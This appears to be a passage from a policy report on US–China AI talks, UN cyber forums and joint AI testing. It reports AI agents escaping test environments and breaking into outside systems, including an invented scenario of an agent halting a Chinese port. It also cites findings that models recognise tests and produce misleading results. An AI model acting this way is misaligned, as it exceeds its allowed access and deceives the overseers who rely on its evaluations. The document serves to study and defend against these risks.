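It is unclear from these accounts whether the promised exchange took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government's account of the summit included answers to the questions on the Chinese list.

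The agreement that Bessent described is also uncertain. Xinhua reported that Xi asked for human control of AI in general, but its account does not mention military decisions. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The difference matters in cybersecurity, where an army might use an AI agent to cut off an intruder within seconds, before an officer could read the alert. A rule about all military decisions could forbid this, while a rule about major actions probably would not. Under either phrase, it is unclear whether an officer is sufficiently "involved" after telling an agent to disable an enemy's power grid and leaving it to choose the method and timing.

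### What Beijing wants from the talks

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials were at first sceptical of Mythos Preview, suspecting American hype or an excuse to keep Chinese users out. She thinks their doubts then turned into a more specific worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while China's telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed to those tools. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

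This worry gives Beijing a reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. It also means each government now regards the other's models as a threat. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. His remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which is what Beijing fears.

AI Safety in China collected the views of several Chinese experts around the time of the May summit. The experts do not speak for the government, but their views suggest which terms it might accept. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred small projects, such as exchanges on safety testing, a shared vocabulary of risk, and exercises in which officials practise responding to an imagined incident. One of her concerns was that a government might mistake another country's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

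Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also favoured exchanges on incidents and testing, as long as they were reciprocal. She warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. She also objected to using security as a general reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific contacts. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, wanted to start from the 2024 nuclear statement, extend it to Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed rules to support it. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the governments would have to negotiate which uses to forbid.

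Cai also opposed leaving AI governance to the two countries alone, arguing that developing countries must have a part in it. China's foreign ministry likewise said it was willing to keep talking to Washington, but called for the United Nations to play the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump rejects global rules altogether. The two positions are compatible only if a bilateral arrangement is modest enough that Washington does not regard it as global regulation and Beijing can present it as a step towards a wider system.

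### Four designs for the dialogue

American specialists disagree about the purpose of the dialogue. The Brookings proposal presents its plan alongside those of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank; Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consultancy; and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official. The entries on trust and leverage explain what each plan implies.

| Design | What the governments would do | How much trust it needs | Role of leverage |
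|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Experts meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards | Little at first, and contact should build more | None, because nobody bargains |
| Parallel action (Sheehan) | Each side takes safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other about them | Little, because no measure depends on the other side | None |
| Red lines and crisis management (Triolo) | Define unacceptable acts, and set up a way to handle emergencies | Enough to believe a warning in a crisis | Both sides fear escalation |
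| Mutual constraints (McGuire) | Accept some limits on AI development, with modest ones for the United States | A lot, or a reliable way to check | The United States negotiates from a technical lead |

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of parallel action from Sheehan, so the two proposals are closely related. They would limit the agenda to dangers that engineers can study, such as AI-assisted hacking, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure, and would exclude chip exports and Chinese access to American models. They would welcome joint work on making open-source models safer but would not press China to stop releasing them, since China would see that as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

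MacCarthy and Schonander's best example is the nuclear statement of 2024, which shows where parallel action works. A government gains from keeping humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever its rival does. It likewise gains from testing models before release, because it learns what its own criminals might do with them. Other measures bring much less benefit if only one side takes them, because attackers can switch to the other country's models, a problem known as safety arbitrage. Each government might therefore wait for the other to go first. A bargain would help most with these measures, but MacCarthy and Schonander want to leave bargaining out.

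Triolo's red lines would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of the early talks. The two countries would struggle to agree on a red line for cyber operations, since they spy on each other's networks and neither wants to describe what it does. Triolo expected less from the first meeting. In July he told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

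He has also proposed that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of the new models. This would respond directly to the fear that Lee describes. It would also give Chinese engineers experience with a model that could attack American networks, and Triolo recognised that the idea of Chinese access had become "politically radioactive" in Washington. Sharing the model's results but not the model itself might be more acceptable. An American company could report flaws it found in widely used Chinese software to the makers without having to reveal how the model worked.

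McGuire's design is the only one of the four that aims to limit how capable the models become. He wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and argues that these do not rule out cooperation on safety. He agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the dialogue should not deal with those controls. A large lead could give China a reason to accept limits to slow its rival, but it could also convince China that the limits were meant to keep it behind. Cai's insistence on reciprocity suggests the second reaction. McGuire's plan also depends more on verification than the other three.

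So far the two governments have chosen parts of the less ambitious proposals. They chose the exchange of test methods that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended, and an incident channel, which is the crisis-management half of Triolo's plan without the red lines. Neither government has announced any limit on its developers. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes McGuire's constraints unlikely soon, though an incident that frightened both governments could change that.

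Even exchanging test methods would need some care, because hacking tasks that measure a model's skill can also be used to train it to hack better. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For instance, officials could explain how they stop a model from leaving its test environment. Both sides need such precautions, and describing them would reveal little about what the model can do once it is outside.

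Asia Society sees a case for starting with nuclear and biological risks, because neither government wants others to acquire nuclear or biological weapons. But cybersecurity is particularly sensitive because of recent Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the dispute over distillation.

### Who speaks for each government?

Asia Society attributes much of the slow progress to a practical problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know how to test AI models often cannot make decisions about them, and those with the authority to decide lack that knowledge. For example, an American tester and a Chinese counterpart may agree that a testing method is good but be unable to make any company use it.

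In the United States, most of the government's testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI examine their models, but it cannot block a release. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director four days after he started because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

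Several other American bodies have a claim to the subject:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, has tried to take the lead on frontier models, but its normal work is coordinating network defence.
- The National Security Agency has more expertise and influence. It also breaks into foreign networks, so Chinese officials would hardly welcome it as a partner in the early talks.
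- The National Nuclear Security Administration has run secret tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, though only for nuclear and radiological risks.
- The State Department's arms-control bureau knows how to negotiate with rivals, but an arms-control approach may suit commercial products badly.

Bessent leads the talks because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that they grew out of. The Treasury has not usually had a large role in AI policy, and his small staff has to coordinate all these agencies.

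Many Chinese bodies share responsibility for AI, but none clearly has the task of judging how dangerous a frontier model is. They include the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, the planning agency, the police, the army, and CnAISDA, a network of technical institutions. An American official who wanted to compare test results would not know which body could speak for the Chinese government.

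Placing the talks inside the trade negotiations has advantages, since Bessent and He meet regularly and both have their presidents' confidence. But it also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and chips, which MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to avoid. The American trade representative said that chip controls were not on the September agenda, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. That may have protected the AI discussion at that meeting. If the trade talks collapsed, though, the two countries would have no separate meeting for the AI dialogue.

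Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce political oversight, contacts between technical bodies, and a few narrow confidence-building measures. California might move sooner. Yuyuan Tantian quoted a state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that the state could first build trust and a framework that others could adopt. California can regulate the many AI companies based there, but it could not respond to a warning from Beijing on behalf of the United States.

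### One incident, step by step

An invented case shows what the channel would have to do. On a Wednesday evening in December, an American company is testing an AI agent. A wrong setting lets the agent onto the open internet, where it breaks into the scheduling system of a container port in eastern China. The cranes stop at 9 p.m. Washington time, which is 10 a.m. on Thursday at the port. The port's technicians trace the traffic to a data centre in Virginia.

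Someone first has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, but neither has published a test for "serious". EconoTimes reports that during an internal OpenAI exercise in June, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Such a case can be hard to judge, because an official who looked only at the damage might ignore it, while one who worried about models escaping their limits would want to know immediately.

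A workable threshold could cover both concerns. Governments might report any case in which an AI agent enters another country's systems without permission during a test, and any AI-related failure that interrupts an essential service there. The port case would meet both criteria. Governments would also have to decide whose models the warnings should cover. If a gang in a third country attacked the port with a Chinese open-weight model, it is unclear whether the Chinese government would be expected to report anything, or would even know about the attack.

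The public statements about the US-China channel concern governments and do not say whether a developer must alert its own government. If a US company notices strange traffic in the evening and its lawyers spend the night discussing liability, the US government will have nothing to tell China.

Next, the Chinese officials need somebody to call. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel. A duty officer would have to be available at any hour with an interpreter, understand a technical report, and be able to reach both the company and the White House. Unlike a trade delegation, the Cold War risk reduction centres had staff on duty around the clock. If naval ships also use the port, Chinese officers might use the planned military line instead, and two American offices could give different answers. Huxiu points out that China has not clearly accepted the hotline as its own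 task, even though the American side has put Bessent in charge.

At 9.50 pm a message reaches Beijing, describing the event as an accident and asking China not to retaliate. The message might be genuine, or someone might have forged it to delay the port's defence. AI can imitate a familiar voice, so recognising the caller is no longer enough. The governments could exchange cryptographic keys, which would let each confirm that a message came from the other and had not been altered. They could also agree to call back on a number they already hold. Both methods are cheap, but officials have to set them up before the emergency. They may have done so already without disclosing it, since governments have good reason to keep such details secret.

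Washington could meet a duty to answer without giving an immediate explanation. It could acknowledge a message within half an hour, say what it is checking, and promise another report by a fixed time. Meanwhile, China could block the traffic and disconnect the port, but it would hold off attacking the data centre in Virginia. That pause should be short, because a dishonest government could gain more from a longer one. In its list, Yuyuan Tantian calls for time limits and for consequences if a government fails to report. The United States has not said publicly what should follow an alert.

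At 10.15 pm, the time it announced in advance, the company shuts the agent down, and the port's technicians see the traffic stop. This shows that the caller was in touch with the people who controlled the agent, but not that the break-in was an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack could stage the same shutdown. Chinese investigators would also want to know whether the agent had stolen anything or left itself a way back in.

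A government might also misread a technical event as an attack. A faulty software update could have stopped the cranes, and the traffic from Virginia could have been harmless. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of this risk when governments lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond. The channel would be safer if officials could mark a message as a question, a warning or a confirmed incident, and withdraw it later without embarrassment. Duty officers would start to ignore warnings if they received too many weak ones.

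Some mistakes would never reach the channel. According to a CNN report retold by Huxiu, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot during the spring 2026 conflict with Iran to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst rechecked the report and stopped the operation. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

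Huxiu links this story to the agreement on the channel, which came within days of the CNN report, but neither government has made that connection. A hotline might not have helped, because the officers involved believed their intelligence and saw no AI incident to report. Asking Beijing about the ship could have exposed the error, but if the intelligence had been right, the question would have warned the smugglers. An experienced person inside the American system caught the error by rereading the evidence.

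Officials could find many of the gaps in the channel by practising with an invented case of this kind, as Xiao proposed. Each side would have to name the person who answers the telephone but would not have to reveal anything about its models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could set a date for such an exercise there without first agreeing on what AI companies may build.

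## Can the United Nations build shared expectations?

Most governments are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, but any of them may suffer an AI-driven attack or learn that one came from a data centre on its territory. All of them can take part in two new United Nations forums, which held their first full sessions in July 2026. The Global Mechanism covers the security of computer networks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers AI more broadly.

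### How the Global Mechanism works

The Global Mechanism replaced the working group that ended in July 2025, and unlike that group it is permanent. It is open to every UN member and reports to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, lists its five subjects in *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). Diplomats call them the five pillars:

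1. cyber threats;
2. how international law applies in cyberspace;
3. the eleven voluntary norms;
4. confidence-building measures;
5. capacity-building, which means helping states acquire the skills, staff and institutions they need.

The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with one plenary, or full meeting, in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. The conference can change how the Mechanism works but cannot end it. The chair changes every two years, as EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) explains. The first chair is Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador.

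Two thematic groups, one on specific security problems and one on capacity-building, should do much of the practical work. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled their first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. These informal groups can examine a subject in depth and draft recommendations, which only the plenary can adopt.

The plenary decides everything by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. When the Mechanism met in March to organise its work, states could not adopt an agenda. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, the most contested question was who would appoint the diplomats to run the thematic groups.

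By the first substantive session, held in New York on 20–24 July, López had appointed them herself. States approved an agenda for 2026 and 2027 on the first morning but kept arguing about the appointments. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism on Information and Communications* (2026) consists of speech-recognition transcripts. They contain obvious mistakes and often record an interpreter's English, so their wording is approximate.

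China's delegate objected that nobody had appointed such facilitators without consensus since the UN took up cyber issues. Germany's delegate thought the choice was up to the chair. Kiribati, which has high hopes for the Mechanism, asked only that states settle the matter quickly and not spend the months before December on procedure.

### What governments said about AI in July

Delegations spoke about threats over three meetings, and dozens mentioned AI. Most described the danger similarly, saying that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper and helps people with little skill carry them out. They disagreed about what the Mechanism should do.

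The United States did not mention AI in its statement on threats. According to the United Nations transcript for 21 July, the US delegate wanted states to carry out the existing norms and warned against "searching for gaps that do not exist". The delegate added that "a legally binding agreement is impossible" as long as some members were attacking others.

China's delegate asked for much more, proposing global standards for testing large AI models and arguing that new models had turned a theoretical risk into a real one. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the official text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the proposal. It also objects to companies governing in place of states and to "small-circle governance" replacing international governance. The paper names no company or country, but the objections fit Project Glasswing,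 which had no reported Chinese partners.

The two governments sounded alike on critical infrastructure. The American delegate said that states should not conduct or knowingly support malicious cyber activity against it. China's paper states that "no country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means". Neither statement includes the agreed norm's qualification about international law.

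An exchange at the same meeting suggested how little such statements may matter in a war. Iran accused the United States and Israel of launching more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during the fighting of February 2026. Israel replied that it had acted lawfully. The American delegate told Iran, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing," but neither confirmed nor denied the figure.

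Russia focused on the companies that make the technology. Its delegate complained that large developers, including AI developers, present themselves as neutral businesses while working for their home countries' armies and intelligence agencies. The delegate argued that this undermines trust in the companies' products everywhere.

The European Union reported in the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) that attackers were using new AI models to exploit zero-days "nearly instantly upon their discovery". France's delegate was more cautious and thought AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks but not yet fundamentally altering their nature. Britain's NCSC reached a similar conclusion in November.

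France was more worried about access. It warned of a new divide over who can use frontier models and who can assess their risks for themselves. Algeria feared that the existing digital divide could become a "security divide". Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, said that the malicious use of AI and other cyber threats disproportionately affected developing countries, and asked for money, training and help building national response teams.

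Vanuatu gave the most specific example. It has frequent cyclones and earthquakes, and its people depend on digital warnings when one strikes. A faked evacuation notice or weather report could send people towards the danger and kill them, just as an attack on a hospital could. Elsewhere such a message might count as disinformation, which many governments treat separately from network security.

The International Committee of the Red Cross expected AI to increase the speed, scale and potential harm of cyber operations in war, and was concerned about indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. Its delegate also said, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, that civilian hackers too often ignore or do not know the limits set by humanitarian law. If those hackers delegate the work to AI agents, as Saito and colleagues imagined, the agents may not stay within those limits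 either.

Türkiye had the most detailed plan for AI. It suggested that the Mechanism explore:

1. shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats;
2. voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and releasing highly capable models;
3. responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
4. structured exchange of information about AI-enabled incidents;
5. closer links with international work on AI governance.

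Switzerland saw no need for new norms or confidence-building measures for AI, because the existing ones do not depend on any particular technology. Estonia and New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to discuss how AI changes cyber threats but leave AI governance to other UN forums. Brazil, by contrast, wanted the Mechanism to take in discussions of AI, ransomware and hacking tools that now happen among like-minded countries outside the UN.

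These positions leave some common ground. Türkiye's first and fourth suggestions would require no new rules, and Switzerland also wanted states to develop a common understanding of AI risks. The second and third suggestions would be much harder to agree on, since they concern what companies may build and whom they may serve.

### Who is allowed to brief the diplomats

Companies, universities and campaign groups must apply for accreditation to attend the plenaries, and any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of 92 applicants in the first round, in spring 2026. López then consulted the eight states that had objected. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting, none changed its position.

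Objections came from both sides. Estonia, with the support of every EU member, blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the EU accuses of supporting Russian cyber operations. Russia made much the same complaint about Western technology companies. Italy's delegate mentioned four organisations that Russia had blocked and said that Italy had used their contributions to prepare its own statement.

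States have some reason to want the power to block applicants, since few governments would want to discuss their defences in front of a company they believe helps to attack them. The states also agreed the procedure by consensus. But a state can just as easily block a university laboratory whose findings embarrass it, and outsiders often can't tell which kind of applicant a state has blocked. Estonia published a letter explaining its objection, though it did not have to. Requiring states to give reasons would let them keep the power but make it harder to abuse.

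This matters more for cyber-capable AI than for most subjects at the UN, because private organisations hold much of the evidence. To discuss an AI attack on a hospital, the first thematic group would need to hear from the kinds of organisation that INTAiC is trying to bring together, such as AI developers and security companies. Otherwise, a government without its own experts would have to rely on what other governments chose to tell it.

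Outside experts have other ways to reach diplomats. The United Nations listed a dedicated session for them in the July programme, and Estonia and Latvia organised a separate briefing on frontier AI with a research company, Oxford Information Labs. China's delegate thought such arrangements were enough, since interested countries could listen to non-governmental organisations in another room. But a delegation of one or two people cannot easily attend both the briefing and the plenary, so the countries with the least expertise are the most likely to miss the briefing.

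The thematic groups might be more open. Some delegations believe that informal meetings can hear from experts whom a state has kept out of the plenary, while others want the same rules for all meetings. López has proposed a pool of experts for the groups to draw on. Egypt considered experts essential and wanted delegations to agree on the pool, but did not want states to withhold consent just to keep out people they disliked.

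### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has dedicated bodies for its work on AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and include two people from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The United Nations (2026) announced that the Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a comprehensive one for 2027.

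The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers cyber risk briefly. It says that criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, and warns that more advanced systems may let inexperienced people do the same. AI agents raise urgent questions for cybersecurity because they work quickly and with little oversight. The Panel also found that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. A government that relies on such tests could therefore underestimate a model, even if the testers have enough money and skill.

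These warnings are sound but general, and a ministry choosing which systems to protect first would learn more from AISI's reports. Diplomats would get more use from the Panel's conclusion that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. This conclusion supports the concern France and Algeria raised in New York later that month.

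The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July to discuss international approaches to managing AI (UN News, 2026). It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in 2024. The Panel was due to present its findings there, so governments had its warnings about cyberattacks to consider, along with material on health, education, jobs and human rights.

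*Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, quotes Bengio's complaint that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely determine the speed and direction of AI development. Governments plan to hold the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN* (2026).

The Panel has an advantage over the Mechanism because it does not need governments to approve what it writes. Its report reflects broad agreement among its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. If the Panel found that an open-weight model could break into hospital networks, a government that disliked the finding could not veto it. But the Panel's mandate does not let it tell states what to do about such a model. States in the Mechanism can agree on how they should behave, if none of them objects.

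### Does a shared chair join the two forums?

López chairs the Mechanism and co-chairs the Dialogue. EU Cyber Direct calls this an unusual and possibly short-lived advantage, because two communities that have worked separately now share a leader. Switzerland's delegate was confident that López's involvement in both would help her guide the discussion of AI.

López can help in practical ways. She knows what governments said in each forum, can avoid scheduling the same debate twice, and can suggest experts from one forum to the other. The dispute over accreditation showed that she has no power beyond this. She told delegations at the opening meeting that decisions rested with member states, and she could not persuade eight of them to admit the organisations they had blocked. Her term as chair of the Mechanism also lasts only two years.

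The requests to avoid duplication could widen the gap between the forums. They are reasonable, since small countries lack the resources to have the same argument in two places. Access Now made a similar request in its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, and also asked the Mechanism to recognise that AI tools have glaring security flaws. But some questions belong to both subjects, such as whether a developer should warn national response teams before it publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. A government that did not want to answer could tell the Mechanism that this was a matter of AI governance and tell the Dialogue that it was a matter of international security.

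EU Cyber Direct expects the two discussions to run in parallel unless somebody deliberately connects them, and suggests a shared pool of technical experts. The Panel could also help connect them. It can publish short briefs between its main reports, and could write one on cyber-capable AI for the Mechanism's first thematic group. Diplomats would then have an account of the evidence that did not come from an American company or a rival government. They would still have to negotiate a response, but they might spend less time arguing about whether the danger was real.

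So far, the shared chair gives the UN an opportunity to connect its work on AI and cybersecurity, but the institutions themselves remain separate.

### What universal membership is worth

Including every country has a practical benefit as well as a moral one. Switzerland's delegate noted that attackers commonly route their operations through rented servers and hijacked home devices in third countries. Victims then need help from those countries. They have a basis for asking because every UN member has endorsed the norm that states should not let others misuse their territory. A group of close allies could write a stricter rule, but could not expect officials outside the group to follow it.

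Small countries also have experience that larger ones can use, but they might never get to share it in a forum of major powers. In June 2025 a ransomware attack encrypted Tonga's national health records, and its hospitals went back to pen and paper. Tonga restored the system with help from its partners and later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly attributing the attack to an affiliate of a known ransomware group.

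The main drawback is that the process is slow. The last text on AI and cybersecurity that all states had agreed to predated Mythos Preview, and they held their first substantive discussion in the Mechanism more than three months after Anthropic announced the model. If the thematic groups drafted recommendations that December, the plenary could adopt them in 2027 at the earliest. By then, developers would probably have released several more generations of models.

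The Mechanism's permanence could slow this further. EU Cyber Direct points out that the old working groups often reached agreement because their mandates were about to run out. The Mechanism has no such deadline, although the review conference may provide some pressure. But permanence also lets states add a subject such as AI agents to the agenda without first negotiating a new forum.

China's delegate defended the consensus rule by arguing that conclusions matter as global rules only if every country can accept them. The wide support for the eleven norms partly supports this argument, but the rule also lets a state block an idea because of an unrelated quarrel. China objected even to letting the chair pick the most widely supported subjects for the first thematic group, because it thought this would turn consensus into a kind of vote.

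Lack of staff and expertise is a less visible obstacle. A state that cannot follow a technical discussion has little influence, even though its vote counts equally. Kiribati insisted on being able to join the thematic groups online, because its capital is so far from New York, and asked for a short list of subjects. Other delegations requested simultaneous interpretation and clear timetables for the two groups. These requests matter because a diplomat who cannot understand a briefing on AI agents, or has to be in another meeting, will probably rely on a larger country's summary.

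### What states could realistically agree

The thematic groups' most useful early product would be a contact directory that works in an emergency. States already have the previous working group's list, but it helps only if the people listed respond. In July Russia complained that the governments accusing it of cyberattacks had not used the directory. France and Germany replied that they had raised the matter through appropriate channels, a disagreement that the directory cannot settle.

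Like other incident channels, the directory would work best for attacks that no government had ordered. States could agree on a short standard message giving the time of the attack, the source of the traffic, the systems affected, whether the attack is continuing and whether the victim suspects an AI agent. They could also test whether contacts answer at night. Zimbabwe asked for more countries to join the practice exercises, and one of those exercises could use a case involving AI. None of this would require a new norm or reveal anything about a country's hacking tools.

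States could also agree on how existing norms apply to AI. The Netherlands suggested giving the thematic groups fictional scenarios and asking each state what responsible behaviour would look like. The invented attack on Belmar's hospitals would be a good scenario because it raises questions that the norms leave open, such as how soon Arden should acknowledge a warning.

The answers would not be binding, but if most governments said they would acknowledge such a warning within a few hours, a victim would know when to expect a reply, and a state that stayed silent for a week would have to explain itself. This approach also suits governments that oppose new norms, since it only clarifies existing ones. The United States leaves room for it by calling for practical implementation in its statement, although it might resist any text that singled out AI. Iran might too, because it wants the Mechanism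 to deal with threats states have already named before taking up new ones.

The groups might not need to negotiate a written text. The Netherlands preferred to have the facilitators report orally to the plenary, because drafting sessions would take up much of the groups' time. However, a victim could not quote an oral report with the same authority as an agreed document. Germany suggested combining an oral report on the discussion with written recommendations wherever states had reached consensus.

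Training is the easiest measure to agree on, since nearly every government supports it. The African Group wants a voluntary UN fund and a fellowship programme. Thailand asked the capacity-building group to prioritise advanced threats, including those related to AI, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. A useful course might teach a national response team how to check the flaws that an AI scanner reports, decide which to repair first and pass the results to the software's makers. However, a team trained to use a frontier model for defence still needs access to one.

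China's proposal for global testing standards is unlikely to succeed in the Mechanism soon. American officials do not want the UN to set rules for AI companies, and the few governments that can test frontier models have reasons to keep their tests secret. States might agree on something smaller, such as common terms for describing an AI-enabled incident. Brazil and Cuba asked for a common vocabulary of cyber threats.

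Other ideas would be harder to achieve. The United States would openly oppose a new treaty, and both it and China would have to accept any UN limits on releasing open-weight models. The Mechanism cannot order a company to give Algeria or Vanuatu access to its best model. Cuba wants the multilateral system to determine the origin of cyberattacks "in an unequivocal and unbiased way". A body set up to do this would need evidence that governments now withhold even from their allies, and a state that expected to be named as an attacker could use the consensus rule to block the body's creation.

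## What can smaller groups of states and technical bodies do?

The UN's Global Mechanism acts only when every member agrees, so it is too slow to respond to a newly found software flaw. Smaller groups can act sooner because their members already know one another or work on the same narrow task. The groups differ mainly in who belongs to them and whom they can influence.

| Group | Who takes part | What it can deliver | Main limit |
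|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI testing institutes | Ten government bodies, none from China | Shared test methods and joint tests | No power over developers |
| National cyber agencies | The Five Eyes, with other partners for some projects | Quick joint warnings and technical advice | Operators can ignore the advice |
| Emergency response teams | Hundreds of public and private teams | Passing on reports and repairs during an incident | Some countries have a weak team or none |
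| Financial Stability Board | Financial authorities, including American and Chinese ones | Shared expectations for banks | No authority over AI developers |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Political backing and joint policy | Leaves out China and all developing countries |
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | New projects and company pledges | Long gaps between meetings |

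### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists member institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to MeriTalk's *State, Commerce Launch International Network on AI Safety*. Britain now coordinates it. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the new name to a shift towards rigorous and comparable measurement.

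The network's third joint test, published in July 2025, included a set of hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, European and Australian testers gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks and 79 tasks that proved much easier. In the basic version, each model tried every task ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time, such as the model's tools or the wording of its instructions, to see how much a score depends on these choices.

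The choice of tasks affected the scores most, and most of the other settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes. Repeating tasks mattered more, and one model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not others. The models also ran into faults in the test set-up, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their ability.

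Such details could easily mislead a minister. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will probably report a failure, while one that allows ten has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success, even though both tested the same model honestly.

The results are dated because both models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Seah and colleagues also cautioned that a low text allowance might hold back more capable models. Their report is inconsistent about the effect of making a model's answers more random. The detailed analysis shows that this hurt the first model, but the closing advice attributes the effect to the second. The advice to try several settings before a full test is sensible either way.

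The United States did not take part in the third test, although the testers used American government code for the harder tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined each institute's role in the three tests, found no later joint exercise. The network has therefore published no joint test of a model since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good testing practice.

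Some members have also cooperated in smaller groups. Haberler's *Güney Kore, yapay zeka standardizasyonunda işbirliği için 4 ülkeyle mutabakat zaptı imzaladı* (2026) reported that South Korea had agreed to work on AI standards with Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada. In October the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with about 30 specialists, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026).

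A joint test of the latest American model would be hard to arrange, because companies control access to closed models and governments keep some of their results secret. The ten institutes could much more easily test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro together, since they wouldn't need anyone's permission. They could then publish a shared judgement, which would be taken more seriously abroad than AISI's alone.

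In October, 420 scientists responded in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) to cases in which models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. They wanted developers and testers to keep cyber-capable models disconnected from the internet at first. They also proposed an international body that would set best practice for containing such models and keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report these failures, which would eventually become public.

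The institute network has the right expertise for this, but it cannot require companies to report anything, and it would have to judge its own members. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) lists Britain's AISI among the organisations whose tests led to unauthorised activity against outside systems. A separate office with its own investigators would be more credible, but governments would have to fund it and give it legal powers.

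### Cyber agencies and response teams

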